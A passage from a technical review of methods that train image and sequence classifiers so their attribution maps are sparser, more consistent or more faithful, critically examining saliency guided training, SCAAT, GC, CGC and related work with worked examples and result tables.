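The extra term is roughly a penalty on the squared gradients of only those inputs whose gradients are already the smallest. In practice, some cross terms remain because, for example, a black pixel can only get brighter.

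This restriction makes early rankings reinforce themselves. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every example, and a linear model starts with the score $1.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. The classification loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose this loss is lowest when the sum is 2. With one input masked, the penalty falls on $x_2$ alone. Training shrinks its weight, the weight of $x_1$ grows to compensate, and the model drifts towards $2x_1$. If the starting weights were 0.9 and 1.1, the model would drift towards $2x_2$. A penalty on both squared weights would instead lead to $x_1 + x_2$, which splits the weight evenly.

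The gradient map (2, 0) describes the final model exactly, but the random starting weights determined which input it highlights. Someone who read the map as a guide to the data would wrongly conclude that $x_2$ carries no evidence. If $x_2$ carried evidence that $x_1$ lacked, reducing its weight to zero would raise the classification loss, and the outcome would depend on $\lambda$.

Self-reinforcement also means that the method can't be relied on to remove a shortcut. If a network has learned to use a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, the tag's pixels have large gradients, so they are never masked. A map that highlights the tag is still faithful, because the network does use the tag, even though it shouldn't. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and found,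 from a few example maps, that saliency guided training did not eliminate shortcut features. To improve accuracy at other hospitals, they therefore added a second step, which slightly alters the masked image to raise the loss.

For a model with two classes, the same expansion gives a penalty of about $\frac{1}{2}p(1-p)(\Delta s)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of one class and $\Delta s$ is the change in the score that the model converts to a probability. The penalty for the same change in score is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by becoming more confident, without relying any less on the masked inputs.

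Saliency guided training has an advantage over a plain gradient penalty, though, because replacing a pixel with a random value is not a small change. In the earlier one-input example, the gradient penalty is zero at $x = 2$, but random replacement will sometimes put $x$ below 1, where the output drops and the KL term increases. So the method can't reach a low loss just by flattening the function near each training image.

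In the same example, the method masks the input only because its gradient is zero. The KL term then discourages the model from using that input, even though the output depends entirely on it. Gradient ranking may therefore select the wrong inputs to suppress when outputs have levelled off, which Sundararajan and colleagues showed can happen.

### Results on digits, text and time series

Ismail and colleagues ran their deletion test for images only on MNIST. Every MNIST digit has a black background, so they could delete a pixel by making it black, a value common in the training images. Photographs have no such neutral value, so accuracy might fall only because the deleted pixels leave holes that look unlike the training images.

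They blackened the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked accuracy, repeating the experiment five times. For each of the gradient-based explainers they tried, accuracy fell faster after saliency guided training. With plain gradients, the area under the accuracy curve fell from 3,360 to 1,818 (lower is better).

General fragility probably doesn't explain the steeper curve, because training a network with half its pixels replaced by static should make it tolerate missing pixels better, which would flatten the curve. But the curve could also be steeper because the network relies on fewer pixels, without any gain in faithfulness. Black also isn't entirely neutral on MNIST, because erasing part of a stroke can turn an 8 into a 3.

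Karkehabadi and colleagues reran the comparison in *SaliencyDecor* and found a smaller improvement, 17% compared with 46% in the original. They report areas of 5,353 for ordinary training and 4,459 for saliency guided training. They masked a quarter of the pixels instead of half and gave the KL term a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, which may account for part of the difference.

Reruns have also found a higher price in accuracy than the original paper did. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

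| Experiment | Dataset | Ordinary | Saliency guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail and colleagues | MNIST | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| | Birds, 260 species | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Karkehabadi | MNIST | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 82.2 |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.6 | 92.8 |
| Xu and colleagues, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 91.0 | 89.2 |
| | ImageNet | 68.7 | 65.3 |
| Xu and colleagues, VGG-16 | ImageNet | 74.4 | 68.4 |

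The largest losses, 3.4 and 6.0 points, are on ImageNet, which Ismail and colleagues did not test. The reruns that found losses of more than a point come from groups proposing a rival method, so they may have tuned saliency guided training less carefully than their own method. Karkehabadi, who was not proposing a rival, found smaller losses, but also that the networks became easier to fool with deliberately altered images. Later experiments found the opposite, so the effect on robustness is unsettled.

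For text, Ismail and colleagues used three datasets from the ERASER benchmark and a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. On film reviews, comprehensiveness with gradient maps rose modestly, from 0.200 to 0.240. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the scores hardly changed. On e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, random words got better sufficiency scores than the words the explainers chose.

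Short texts may partly explain the e-SNLI result. They average 16 words, and ERASER's cut-offs include the top 1% and top 5%, each of which is less than one word of an average text. Whatever the cause, a change in an explainer's score after regularization means little when the explainer does worse than chance. Accuracy rose slightly on all three datasets, but for film reviews the rise amounts to about two of the 200 reviews in the test set.

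Attribution maps can be tested without deleting inputs by using synthetic time series, because the experimenter knows which inputs carry the information. Ismail and colleagues used ten datasets in which each example is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 features. In part of the grid, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They measured each map's precision and recall in identifying that part, and subtracted the score of a random ranking for the same model. Almost every network classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results.

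When the published scores are averaged over the ten datasets, precision above random rose with all six explainers for temporal convolutional networks, which slide learned filters along the time axis. With gradient maps, it rose from 0.11 to 0.17. But on a dataset where the class depends on when the signal occurs, precision fell with all six explainers, in the worst case from 0.237 to 0.035.

For Transformers, the same averages mostly got worse. Precision fell for five of the six explainers, for example from 0.061 to 0.044 with integrated gradients. Average recall, the measure of coverage, fell for four of the six and rose by no more than 0.002 for the other two, although the supplement describes it as improving. With an ordinary recurrent network, the precision of gradient maps was below random on all ten datasets, with or without the extra training.

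These scores compare each map with the informative area of the input, which may differ from the area the model uses. In the simplest dataset, 900 cells all carry the same signal, so a network could classify perfectly using only a few dozen. A faithful map of that network would cover little of the informative area and get a low recall score. Higher recall could therefore mean that the network uses more cells rather than that the map is more faithful.

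Saliency guided training is also slow, because each batch needs an extra backward pass to rank the inputs and another run on the masked copies. On CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 75 seconds, compared with 24 for ordinary training. Ismail and colleagues report averages of 124 epochs for saliency guided training and 118 for ordinary training, so the whole run would take about 155 minutes instead of 47. They also tried fine-tuning a network that had already finished ordinary training, which took 70 more epochs on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, fine-tuning achieved about 70% of the improvement in the deletion area that full saliency guided training did.

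### Searching for the worst perturbation

Adding random noise to the low-ranked pixels is a weak test of whether a model still uses them, because the effects of many small changes partly cancel. If 1,000 pixels have equal gradients and each is nudged up or down at random, their combined effect is typically about 32 times that of one pixel, compared with 1,000 times if every nudge pushes the output in the same direction.

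SCAAT, short for saliency constrained adaptive adversarial training, uses coordinated nudges. For each image, Xu and colleagues rank the pixels by absolute gradient, averaged over small regions, and leave the high-ranked ones alone. They then search for the change to the lowest share $q$ of pixels that alters the output most, keeping every pixel within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of its true value:

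$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta} D\big(f_\theta(X+\delta)\,\|\,f_\theta(X)\big), \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon, \quad \delta_i = 0 \text{ for high-ranked } i$$

Here $D$ is a symmetrical version of the KL divergence. The search takes four gradient steps. The training loss then has the same form as before, with $X + \delta^*$ in place of the masked image:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(X), y) + \lambda D\big(f_\theta(X + \delta^*)\,\|\,f_\theta(X)\big)$$

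Unlike ordinary adversarial training, which may alter every pixel, SCAAT lets the network stay sensitive to the pixels it ranks highly.

SCAAT also replaces the fixed $k$ with a separate share $q$ for each image. After a warm-up period, $q$ rises by a small step when the network still classifies the altered image correctly and falls when it doesn't. Pathology slides that are mostly uninformative tissue end up with a large share, and crowded slides with a small one. Adapting the share preserves accuracy better than fixing it. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 90.5% with adaptive shares, 89.0% with a fixed share and 91.0% with ordinary training.

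The maps became much sparser. On ImageNet, their Gini index rose from 0.455 to 0.601, while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Training took 2.5 times as long as usual. With a single search step, it took 1.4 times as long, and the Gini index still reached 0.578.

Ranking by plain gradients carries the same risk here as in saliency guided training. Xu and colleagues also tried ranking by SmoothGrad, which they say identifies the unimportant pixels more precisely. This improved the results further, but training required far more computation.

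### A test that nearly repeats the training loss

Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness with the least-relevant-first AOPC, where lower is better. They replaced the lowest-ranked 20% of each test image with random pixels in 20 steps. For gradient maps of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the AOPC was 0.22 with ordinary training, 0.0146 with saliency guided training and 0.00018 with SCAAT.

Those differences are very large, but the test closely resembles the training. Saliency guided training replaces low-ranked pixels with random values and penalizes any change in the output. The test measures how much the output changes when low-ranked regions are replaced with random values. A good score mainly confirms that training reduced this change and that the reduction carries over to new images.

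The overlap is less complete for SCAAT, which trains only on changes smaller than $\varepsilon$. Its networks' outputs also barely change under full replacement, so their insensitivity extends well beyond the range of changes they were trained on. The training did not guarantee this, since a network could have flattened its output only close to each training image. But a network whose output was unaffected by small patches of noise anywhere in the image would also score well, whatever its map looked like.

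Saliency guided training sometimes scored worse than ordinary training even on this favourable test. On PCAM, a set of small images from slides of lymph node tissue, its score with plain gradients was 0.00625, worse than the 0.0032 of ordinary training. It was also worse with SmoothGrad, but slightly better with integrated gradients. Removing low-ranked regions hardly affected the ordinary network, so there was little room for improvement.

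Xu and colleagues recommend a different main measure of faithfulness, the most-relevant-first AOPC divided by the least-relevant-first AOPC. A high ratio should mean that the top-ranked inputs matter much more than the bottom-ranked ones. On CIFAR-10 the ratio was 2.18 with ordinary training, 17.1 with saliency guided training and 960 with SCAAT.

The last two columns of the table give the most-relevant-first fall for gradient maps, calculated by multiplying the ratio by its denominator. The calculation uses rounded averages, and the results would be inaccurate if Xu and colleagues took the ratio for each image before averaging.

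| Dataset and training | Least relevant first | Ratio | Most relevant first (recovered) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.22 | 2.18 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, saliency guided | 0.0146 | 17.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, SCAAT | 0.00018 | 960 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| PCAM, ordinary | 0.0032 | 78.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| PCAM, saliency guided | 0.00625 | 38.4 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| PCAM, SCAAT | 0.00023 | 1,030 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
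| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.0852 | 3.84 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet, saliency guided | 0.0421 | 5.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, SCAAT | 0.00098 | 321 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, removing the top-ranked regions did less damage after either kind of special training than after ordinary training. The ratio for SCAAT rose 440-fold only because its denominator shrank about 1,200-fold, while its numerator fell by nearly two thirds. Subtracting the denominator from the numerator, instead of dividing, reverses the order and puts ordinary training first.

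The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is so small. If the least-relevant-first fall in the model's confidence had been 0.00036 instead of 0.00018, the ratio would have halved, although a difference of 0.00018 is negligible.

The networks may have become more tolerant of losing any inputs, so the smaller falls when the most relevant inputs are removed first don't prove that the maps got worse. Removing inputs at random from each network as a baseline would have separated the two effects.

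SCAAT does better on ImageNet. For gradient maps, the recovered fall is about the same as with ordinary training and the difference between the two removal orders is larger, so the improvement holds with either division or subtraction. For integrated gradients, the recovered fall rose from 0.18 to 0.37. This is the best evidence in these experiments that training improved the top of a ranking, although a network that relies on fewer regions could produce the same numbers.

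### Later variants

Several later methods keep the masking and the KL term but change how they choose which inputs to mask. Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan (2023), in *SMOOT*, object to using the same $k$ for every image. They masked the pixels with the highest gradients first and expected performance to fall steadily, but for 16% of the CIFAR-10 test images it rose before it fell. They take this as a sign that the network was attending to irrelevant pixels. It could equally mean that the gradient ranking was wrong for those images, which would be a problem for any method that uses the ranking in training.

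SMOOT starts by masking 50% of each image and then adjusts that share between 20% and 80%. The share goes up in the next epoch if the network is more confident on the masked copy than on the original, and down if it is less confident. As with SCAAT's rule, how much of each image counts as irrelevant depends on the network's behaviour.

*SaliencyDecor* instead changes the network's internal features. The paper argues that when several features carry the same information, the gradient spreads over all of them and the map blurs. The method therefore transforms the features to be uncorrelated and penalizes any correlation that remains. The MNIST deletion area fell to 3,707, from 4,459 for plain saliency guided training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.1%, above both saliency guided training (92.8%) and ordinary training (94.6%). Masking 25%, 50% or 75% of the pixels changed accuracy by less than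 half a point, so this version seems much less sensitive to $k$.

A DNA variant shows how easily the ranking can lose its connection to the prediction. In *AttnGen*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) classify sequences of 200 letters as human or worm. They replace the gradient with what they call attention scores, which take less computation. The network represents each of the four DNA letters by a learned list of 128 numbers. A position's score is the average of its letter's 128 numbers, rescaled so that the scores in a sequence sum to 1.

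That formula gives every A in a sequence the same score, whatever its position or neighbours. Masking the lowest 10% therefore removes copies of whichever letter has the smallest average, rather than the positions that matter least to the prediction. Accuracy still rose from 95.8% to 96.7%, in runs with a single random seed. It fell to 95.6% with half the positions masked and to 79.8% with three quarters masked.

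Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi also found that removing the most important letters reduced accuracy from 96.9% to near chance. But they ranked the letters by gradient for this test, so the result is not evidence that the attention scores are faithful.

Saliency guided training itself is still in use. *Resource-efficient medical image classification for edge devices* (2025) applies it to diagnostic images and describes it as ensuring that models focus on the most diagnostically relevant features. The loss can't ensure this, because it contains information only about which features the network currently responds to, not which ones are diagnostic.

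### Masking the high-ranked inputs instead

Some methods alter the inputs that matter most to the model to make it learn additional evidence. *CHALLENGER* (Tomani and Cremers, 2022) ranks inputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. It then picks the inputs with either the strongest positive or the strongest negative relevance. It lowers those inputs by a fixed amount in a quarter of the training examples, raises them in another quarter, and leaves the remaining half unchanged.

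The method was meant to improve predictions and make confidence better calibrated, not to produce cleaner maps. It raised the accuracy of a network trained on only 30 MNIST digits, three per class, to 71%. The average similarity between the network's filters, which detect patterns in the input, also fell by a third.

On the model with two identical inputs, penalizing reliance on the highest-ranked input has the opposite effect to masking low-ranked inputs. The penalty falls on whichever weight is larger, so the weights approach each other and the score settles near $x_1 + x_2$. The resulting gradient map, (1, 1), is less sparse than the (2, 0) that masking produces. Each map describes its own model exactly, but (1, 1) also better shows where the evidence lies in the data.

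## Training for attributions that stay the same under augmentation

If a classifier recognises a dog by its head in both a photograph and its mirror image, a faithful map should highlight the head in both, even though its position may have changed. Consistency methods train the network to meet this expectation. The pairs of images come from augmentation, the flipped, cropped and rotated copies that most image classifiers already train on, so nobody has to mark the head by hand.

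### What consistency requires

Let $A(x)$ be the attribution map of an image $x$, and let $t$ be a flip, crop or rotation. The map is consistent under $t$ if

$$A(t(x)) = t(A(x))$$

The left side is the map of the transformed image, and the right side is the map of the original image, transformed afterward. Mathematicians call this equality equivariance.

If flipping the input never changes a model's output, its gradient maps are consistent under flips. For example, suppose the model is $f(x) = x_1x_2$ and a flip swaps the two inputs. The gradient is (3, 2) at the input (2, 3) and (2, 3) at the input (3, 2), so the map flips along with the input. For integrated gradients to be consistent, the flip must also leave the baseline unchanged. With a baseline of (0, 0), both inputs get the map (3, 3). With a baseline of (1, 0), the maps are (1.5, 4.5) and (2, 4), which are not mirror images. Crabbé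 and van der Schaar (2023) found the same dependence on the baseline in experiments reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. An inconsistent map can therefore come from the attribution method, and a consistency penalty then trains the network to make up for a badly chosen baseline.

An inconsistent map can also be correct. The earlier linear model $3x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.1x_3 - 0.1x_4$ has the gradient map (3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1) for every input. Reversing the order of the inputs would change a consistent map to (−0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 3). But the model still depends mostly on whichever value comes first, so the unchanged map is faithful. Training can make the map consistent only by giving mirror-image positions equal weights, which may produce a better model for photographs.

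Consistency also does not make a map faithful. Suppose an explainer ignores the model and returns the same white disk in the centre of every image. The disk looks the same after a flip or a rotation about its centre, so the map for a transformed image matches the transformed map for the original. The explainer is perfectly consistent under these transformations, yet its maps contain no information about the model. Off-centre crops would reveal the problem, because the disk stays in the middle while the picture moves, but a map with the same score everywhere is consistent under crops too.

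Nobody would choose such an explainer. The danger is that training changes the network until an ordinary explainer returns something similar.

Consistency is different from stability under changes too small to see, where the map should stay put instead of moving with the picture. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, train for stability using integrated gradients. For each training image $x$, they search the set $N(x, \varepsilon)$ of nearly identical images for the $x'$ that shifts the attributions most, and penalize the shift:

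$$\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x, \varepsilon)} \big\| \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x') \big\|_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, and $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x, x')$ divides the change in that loss between $x$ and $x'$ among the pixels. The penalty sums the absolute values of these attributions, so attributions of $5$ at one pixel and $-5$ at another add 10 to the penalty, even though they cancel in the loss.

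Chen and colleagues then altered test photographs of flowers to disrupt the maps without changing the predictions. In an ordinary network, only 8% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. With their best variant, 66% did, but accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, object that this penalty treats a given change the same at important and unimportant pixels, so they weight each change by the pixel's original attribution. Chen and colleagues note that a robust attribution isn't necessarily correct. The white disk, for example, is as robust as a map can be. However, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness.

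### From better labels to better maps

Consistency training began as a way to improve accuracy. In *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019) worked with pictures with several labels each, such as "hat" and "long sleeves" for a photograph of a person. They computed maps with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights the last layer's feature maps by the classifier's weights for a label. Even networks trained on flipped copies produced maps highlighting different regions in a picture and its mirror image. Guo and colleagues therefore ran both versions through the network and penalized the squared difference between $t(A(x))$ and $A(t(x))$ for every label.

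The measure of success was mean average precision, which summarizes how well a network ranks pictures for each label. On a collection of pictures of people labelled with 14 attributes, a ResNet-50 scored 83.4% with ordinary training and 84.2% when flipped copies were added to the training data. The consistency loss for flips raised this to 86.3%, and a further loss for changes of scale raised it to 86.8%. A loss for small shifts made almost no difference, because convolutional networks already respond to a shifted picture in nearly the same way. Requiring agreement between the network's internal features (85.1%) or final predictions (85.4%) helped less than requiring agreement between the maps.

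On test pictures, the average squared inconsistency under flips fell from 93.2 to 2.9. Part of this drop could come from smaller scores overall, since halving every score in the maps would cut the squared difference to a quarter. The classification loss limits this shrinkage, because the average of a CAM map equals the label's score apart from a constant. Guo and colleagues did not test faithfulness. Their accuracy results show that training improved the network but don't measure how well the maps describe it.

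Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021), in *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, set out to improve the maps themselves. Their method, GC (for Grad-CAM consistency), uses an unusual transformation. It puts a training image $x$ of class $y$ in a random cell of a two-by-two grid and fills the other cells with images of other classes. If $x$ shows a keyboard, the "keyboard" map of the whole grid $c$ should be the original map of $x$ in its own cell and zero in the other three. With $\tilde{A}_y$ for this target and all maps rescaled to sum to 1, the loss is

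$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \big\| A_y(c) - \tilde{A}_y \big\|_1$$

A disk in the centre of the grid or a uniform map would do badly on this loss, because three quarters of either would lie on the wrong images.

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the share of the map on the three distractor images fell from 21.5% to 7.4%. This metric is similar to the quantity in the loss, but it is measured on new images. The share inside the object's bounding box, which Pillai and Pirsiavash call the content heatmap, rose from 54.8% to 59.4%, and accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.4%.

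Replacing one layer changed the maps even more. Pillai and Pirsiavash trained a ResNet-18 without the consistency loss, using max pooling instead of average pooling before the final layer. The share inside the box rose from 54.4% to 62.9%, compared with 57.7% for GC. But the share on the distractors also rose, from 24% to 39%, so the maps improved on one measure of location and got worse on the other.

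Pillai and Pirsiavash report that the benefits of GC carry over to two other explainers, tested on everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. The share of the map on the object rose by 2.2 points with one explainer and 0.3 with the other, but the share on the distractors stayed at about 75% and 74%, roughly what a uniform map would give. With Grad-CAM, the distractor share fell by less than a point on COCO, so there was little improvement in it to carry over.

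### Comparing each map with the maps of other images

With flips and crops, a network can make two maps of the same image agree by making all its maps alike. Pillai, Pirsiavash and three colleagues address this in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*. Their method, CGC (contrastive Grad-CAM consistency), takes a batch of $n$ images and applies a separate random transformation $t_j$ to each. For image $i$, the loss is

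$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(t_i(A(x_i)),\, A(t_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(t_i(A(x_i)),\, A(t_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two Grad-CAM maps that don't overlap. The constant $\tau$ is 0.5. The loss is low when the two maps of image $i$ resemble each other much more than they resemble the maps of other images.

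If a network's map is always the same disk, every similarity is 1 and the fraction is $1/n$. For the batches of 32 used in testing, that gives a loss of $\ln 32 = 3.47$. The loss is lowest, at 1.65, when the matching maps agree exactly and the others don't overlap with them. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 3.15, only a little better than the constant disk. CGC reduced this to 2.64.

The group also trained a network without the comparison to other images, penalizing only the squared difference between the two maps of each image. Its maps spread over the whole picture, with 39.8% of the attribution inside the object's box, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training and 71.8% for full CGC. Its accuracy was 74.8%, almost the same as CGC's 74.6%. Training can evidently change a network's Grad-CAM maps a great deal with little effect on accuracy. One reason is that each cell in the last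 layer draws on a large part of the photograph, so activity can move from cell to cell even if the network still uses the same pixels.

The contrastive loss rules out constant maps but not every uninformative one. An explainer that traced the outlines in a photograph without using the model would achieve a low loss, because flipping a photograph flips its outlines and different photographs have different outlines. The loss also penalizes some correct maps. If two photographs show dogs in the same position and the network recognizes both by their heads, the maps should look alike, but training pushes them apart.

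The direct evidence on faithfulness is the insertion score for Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet, which rose from 0.486 to 0.522. It is hard to tell how much of the rise comes from the maps without a random baseline for each network.

CGC improved localization much less when the group used a different explainer. With contrastive top-down attention, which traces a prediction back through the network's positive connections, 74.8% of the map was inside the object's box for the ordinary network and 75.5% for the CGC network. With Grad-CAM, the rise was 17 points. Perhaps the ordinary network already relied mostly on the object, and its Grad-CAM maps were misleadingly diffuse. CGC would then have made Grad-CAM more faithful without much change in the evidence the network uses. Or training may have only rearranged activity in the last layer. Location scores can't distinguish between these explanations,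 and in the brain tumour experiment of Akter and colleagues, the deletion score got worse while localization improved.

One of the group's own examples shows how easily a map's location can be confused with its faithfulness. For a photograph of a dogsled, the ordinary network's map highlights the sled, while the CGC network's map highlights the dog. The group counts the CGC map as a failure, but if the CGC network does recognise dogsleds by their dogs, the map is faithful and the problem is in the network.

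CGC lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but raised it on smaller datasets of closely related classes, for example from 83.7% to 85.7% on aircraft. The share inside the box depends heavily on the weight $\lambda$ of the consistency loss. For a ResNet-18, it peaked at 66.2% with $\lambda = 0.5$ and dropped to 52.6%, lower than with ordinary training, with $\lambda = 2$. Training a ResNet-50 took about 100 hours instead of 70, because Grad-CAM already contains a derivative and the optimizer has to differentiate it again.

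### Searching for the regions that drive a prediction

Jiao and colleagues, who criticise GC and CGC for relying on gradient-based maps, use a search instead. It shows the model parts of the image and records how the output changes:

1. Divide the image into 16 regions and start with all of them black.
2. Reveal the region that gives the highest value of a score $\Psi$, then add the next best, and so on. Stop when the model gives its original prediction a probability of at least 0.7. The revealed regions, in order, are the explanation.
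3. Flip or otherwise transform the image, and transform the regions with it.
4. Train the model so that the same regions would win, in the same order, on the transformed image.

If $S$ is the set of revealed regions and $f(S)$ is the probability of the original prediction when only those regions are visible, the score is

$$\Psi(S) = f(S) + \mathrm{conf}(S) + \big(1 - f(X \setminus S)\big)$$

The middle term measures how confident the model is in its prediction from $S$, whatever class that is. The last term is high when hiding only $S$ destroys the original prediction.

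The search itself is a series of discrete choices, so the optimizer can't differentiate through it. Jiao and colleagues penalize wrong rankings instead. At step $i$, let $q_i(r)$ be the score on the transformed image if region $r$ comes next, and let $r_i^*$ be the region that should come next. Every rival $r$ adds a penalty of

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r) - q_i(r_i^*) + \delta\big)$$

and the loss averages these over all steps and rivals. If the margin $\delta$ is 0.1 and the target region scores 1.2, a rival with 1.15 adds 0.05 and a rival with 0.9 adds nothing. A second term penalizes the model if the complete set of target regions doesn't bring the probability up to 0.7 on the transformed image. Both terms apply only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and for which the search found a compact set of regions.

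This makes the white disk a much smaller problem. The search maps depend on the model's outputs, so the search would return the centre of every image only if the model depended on the centre. The map would then be faithful, and the classification loss would rise whenever the object was somewhere else.

The method also avoids second derivatives. For a medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-B/16, it needed 38.9 GB of memory, while CGC needed 64.2 GB. An epoch took 5.4 hours with either method and 2.6 hours with ordinary training. To reach this speed, Jiao and colleagues considered only four candidate regions at a time and applied the loss once every 20 iterations.

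They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16 for two epochs with each method, then evaluated the models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. Stability in the table measures how much the regions selected before and after a flip overlap.

| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Stability (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
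| ViT-B, baseline | 93.6 | 0.14 | 0.4496 | 0.1363 |
| ViT-B, GC | 91.9 | 0.14 | 0.4269 | 0.1002 |
| ViT-B, CGC | 92.6 | 0.13 | 0.4095 | 0.3127 |
| ViT-B, search-based | 93.3 | 0.27 | 0.6840 | 0.0515 |
| ViT-L, baseline | 92.2 | 0.15 | 0.4308 | 0.1396 |
| ViT-L, GC | 89.8 | 0.15 | 0.3910 | 0.0855 |
| ViT-L, CGC | 90.1 | 0.13 | 0.3858 | 0.1264 |
| ViT-L, search-based | 91.9 | 0.23 | 0.5494 | 0.0214 |

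### Scores from the same search

The search that supplied the training targets also produced every stability, insertion and deletion score in the table. The insertion score is the area under $f(S)$ as the search reveals more regions, and the deletion score is the area under $f(X \setminus S)$. Both $f(S)$ and $f(X \setminus S)$ are part of $\Psi$, and the ranking loss trains the network to give the target regions a high $\Psi$. The improvements therefore partly show that this training carried over to new images.

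But the overlap doesn't guarantee good scores. When Jiao and colleagues kept only the $f(S)$ term of $\Psi$, the insertion score on ViT-B fell to 0.278, well below the baseline, even though insertion is computed from $f(S)$. With only the other two terms, the score was 0.666, nearly as high as with all three.

Both scores improved, which suggests that the network's predictions on partly black images now depend more on which regions are visible. If the network had only become more tolerant of black areas, its confidence would have stayed higher in both tests, and the deletion score would have got worse. If it had only become more fragile, the insertion score would have got worse. But this is a change in how concentrated the network's evidence is. The scores don't show that the search described the original network any less faithfully, since it looked for the most influential regions there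 too.

The poor results for GC and CGC also need careful interpretation, because Jiao and colleagues trained both with Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based explainer for transformers, but scored them with the search. The lower insertion scores mean that the search had to reveal more of the image to restore the prediction. They don't show that the networks' Grad-ECLIP maps became less faithful, or contradict the higher insertion score that CGC originally achieved with Grad-CAM. GC improved the deletion score on both networks. CGC's deletion score was much worse than the baseline on ViT-B, at 0.3127, but slightly better on ViT-L.

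Smaller regions tend to score higher on the stability measure, so the gain overstates the improvement in stability. The measure divides the area that the two sets of regions share by the area they cover together. If they cover more than two thirds of the image together, it also multiplies the result by the fraction left uncovered. On ViT-B, the area the search selected fell from 55% of the image to 24%, 31% or 37%, depending on the table in the paper. Two regions placed independently at random would score about 0.08 if each covered 55% of the image, and about 0.18 if each covered 31%. By this rough calculation, smaller regions could account for most of the rise in the score from 0.14 to 0.27.

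The result is weaker with a different explainer, Grad-ECLIP. On ViT-B, the share of the search map inside the object's box rose from 55% to 68%, but for Grad-ECLIP maps it rose only from 74% to 75%. The Grad-ECLIP maps also hit the object about as often as before. On ViT-L, the Grad-ECLIP share rose from 45% to 51%, about the same as with CGC. Jiao and colleagues used Grad-ECLIP, not the search, to check that maps change when the network's weights are scrambled.

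Accuracy on transformed images is better evidence that the network itself changed, because it doesn't depend on any explainer. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent for two convolutional networks.

| Test images | ResNet-50, baseline | ResNet-50, search-based | ConvNeXt-B, baseline | ConvNeXt-B, search-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.34 | 80.22 | 83.75 | 83.45 |
| Crop | 72.58 | 72.61 | 78.07 | 77.94 |
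| Rotation | 67.65 | 68.34 | 75.38 | 75.22 |
| Affine | 77.82 | 78.45 | 80.04 | 80.83 |
| Scaling | 75.82 | 76.67 | 78.89 | 79.71 |

The average gain over the four transformations is 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, which did slightly worse on crops and rotations. These gains are small and come from different networks than the large gains in insertion and deletion. The paper states that ViT-B improved under all the transformations, but the table it cites contains no such results.

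The older methods compare more favorably in ViT-B's results on other difficult test sets. On ObjectNet, where objects appear in varied poses and settings, accuracy was 36.6% after plain fine-tuning, 38.8% with GC, 39.1% with CGC and 40.9% with the search-based method. Training gradient-based maps to agree therefore seems to change how the network classifies, even if agreement between the maps doesn't prove that the network is using the same evidence. The search-based method's lead may be partly due to its learning rate, which was a quarter of the rate for GC and CGC and so would have changed the pretrained network less.

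Its gains in accuracy may also come from augmentation. The loss trains the network to recognise transformed images with most regions blacked out, which could make the network more robust whether or not the order of the regions matters. To test the ranking term, Jiao and colleagues removed it but still required the final set of regions to be sufficient. Accuracy on noisy images was 45.5% without the term and 53.1% with it, but on blurred images the difference was only 0.1 points. They don't report this comparison for flips, crops or rotations, the changes the method is meant to handle.

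## Penalties that make attributions sparse

A sparsity penalty adds a term to the training loss that is large when attribution is spread over many inputs and small when a few inputs hold most of it. This directly targets how concentrated the map is, which masking and consistency training affect only as a side effect.

### Three measures of concentration

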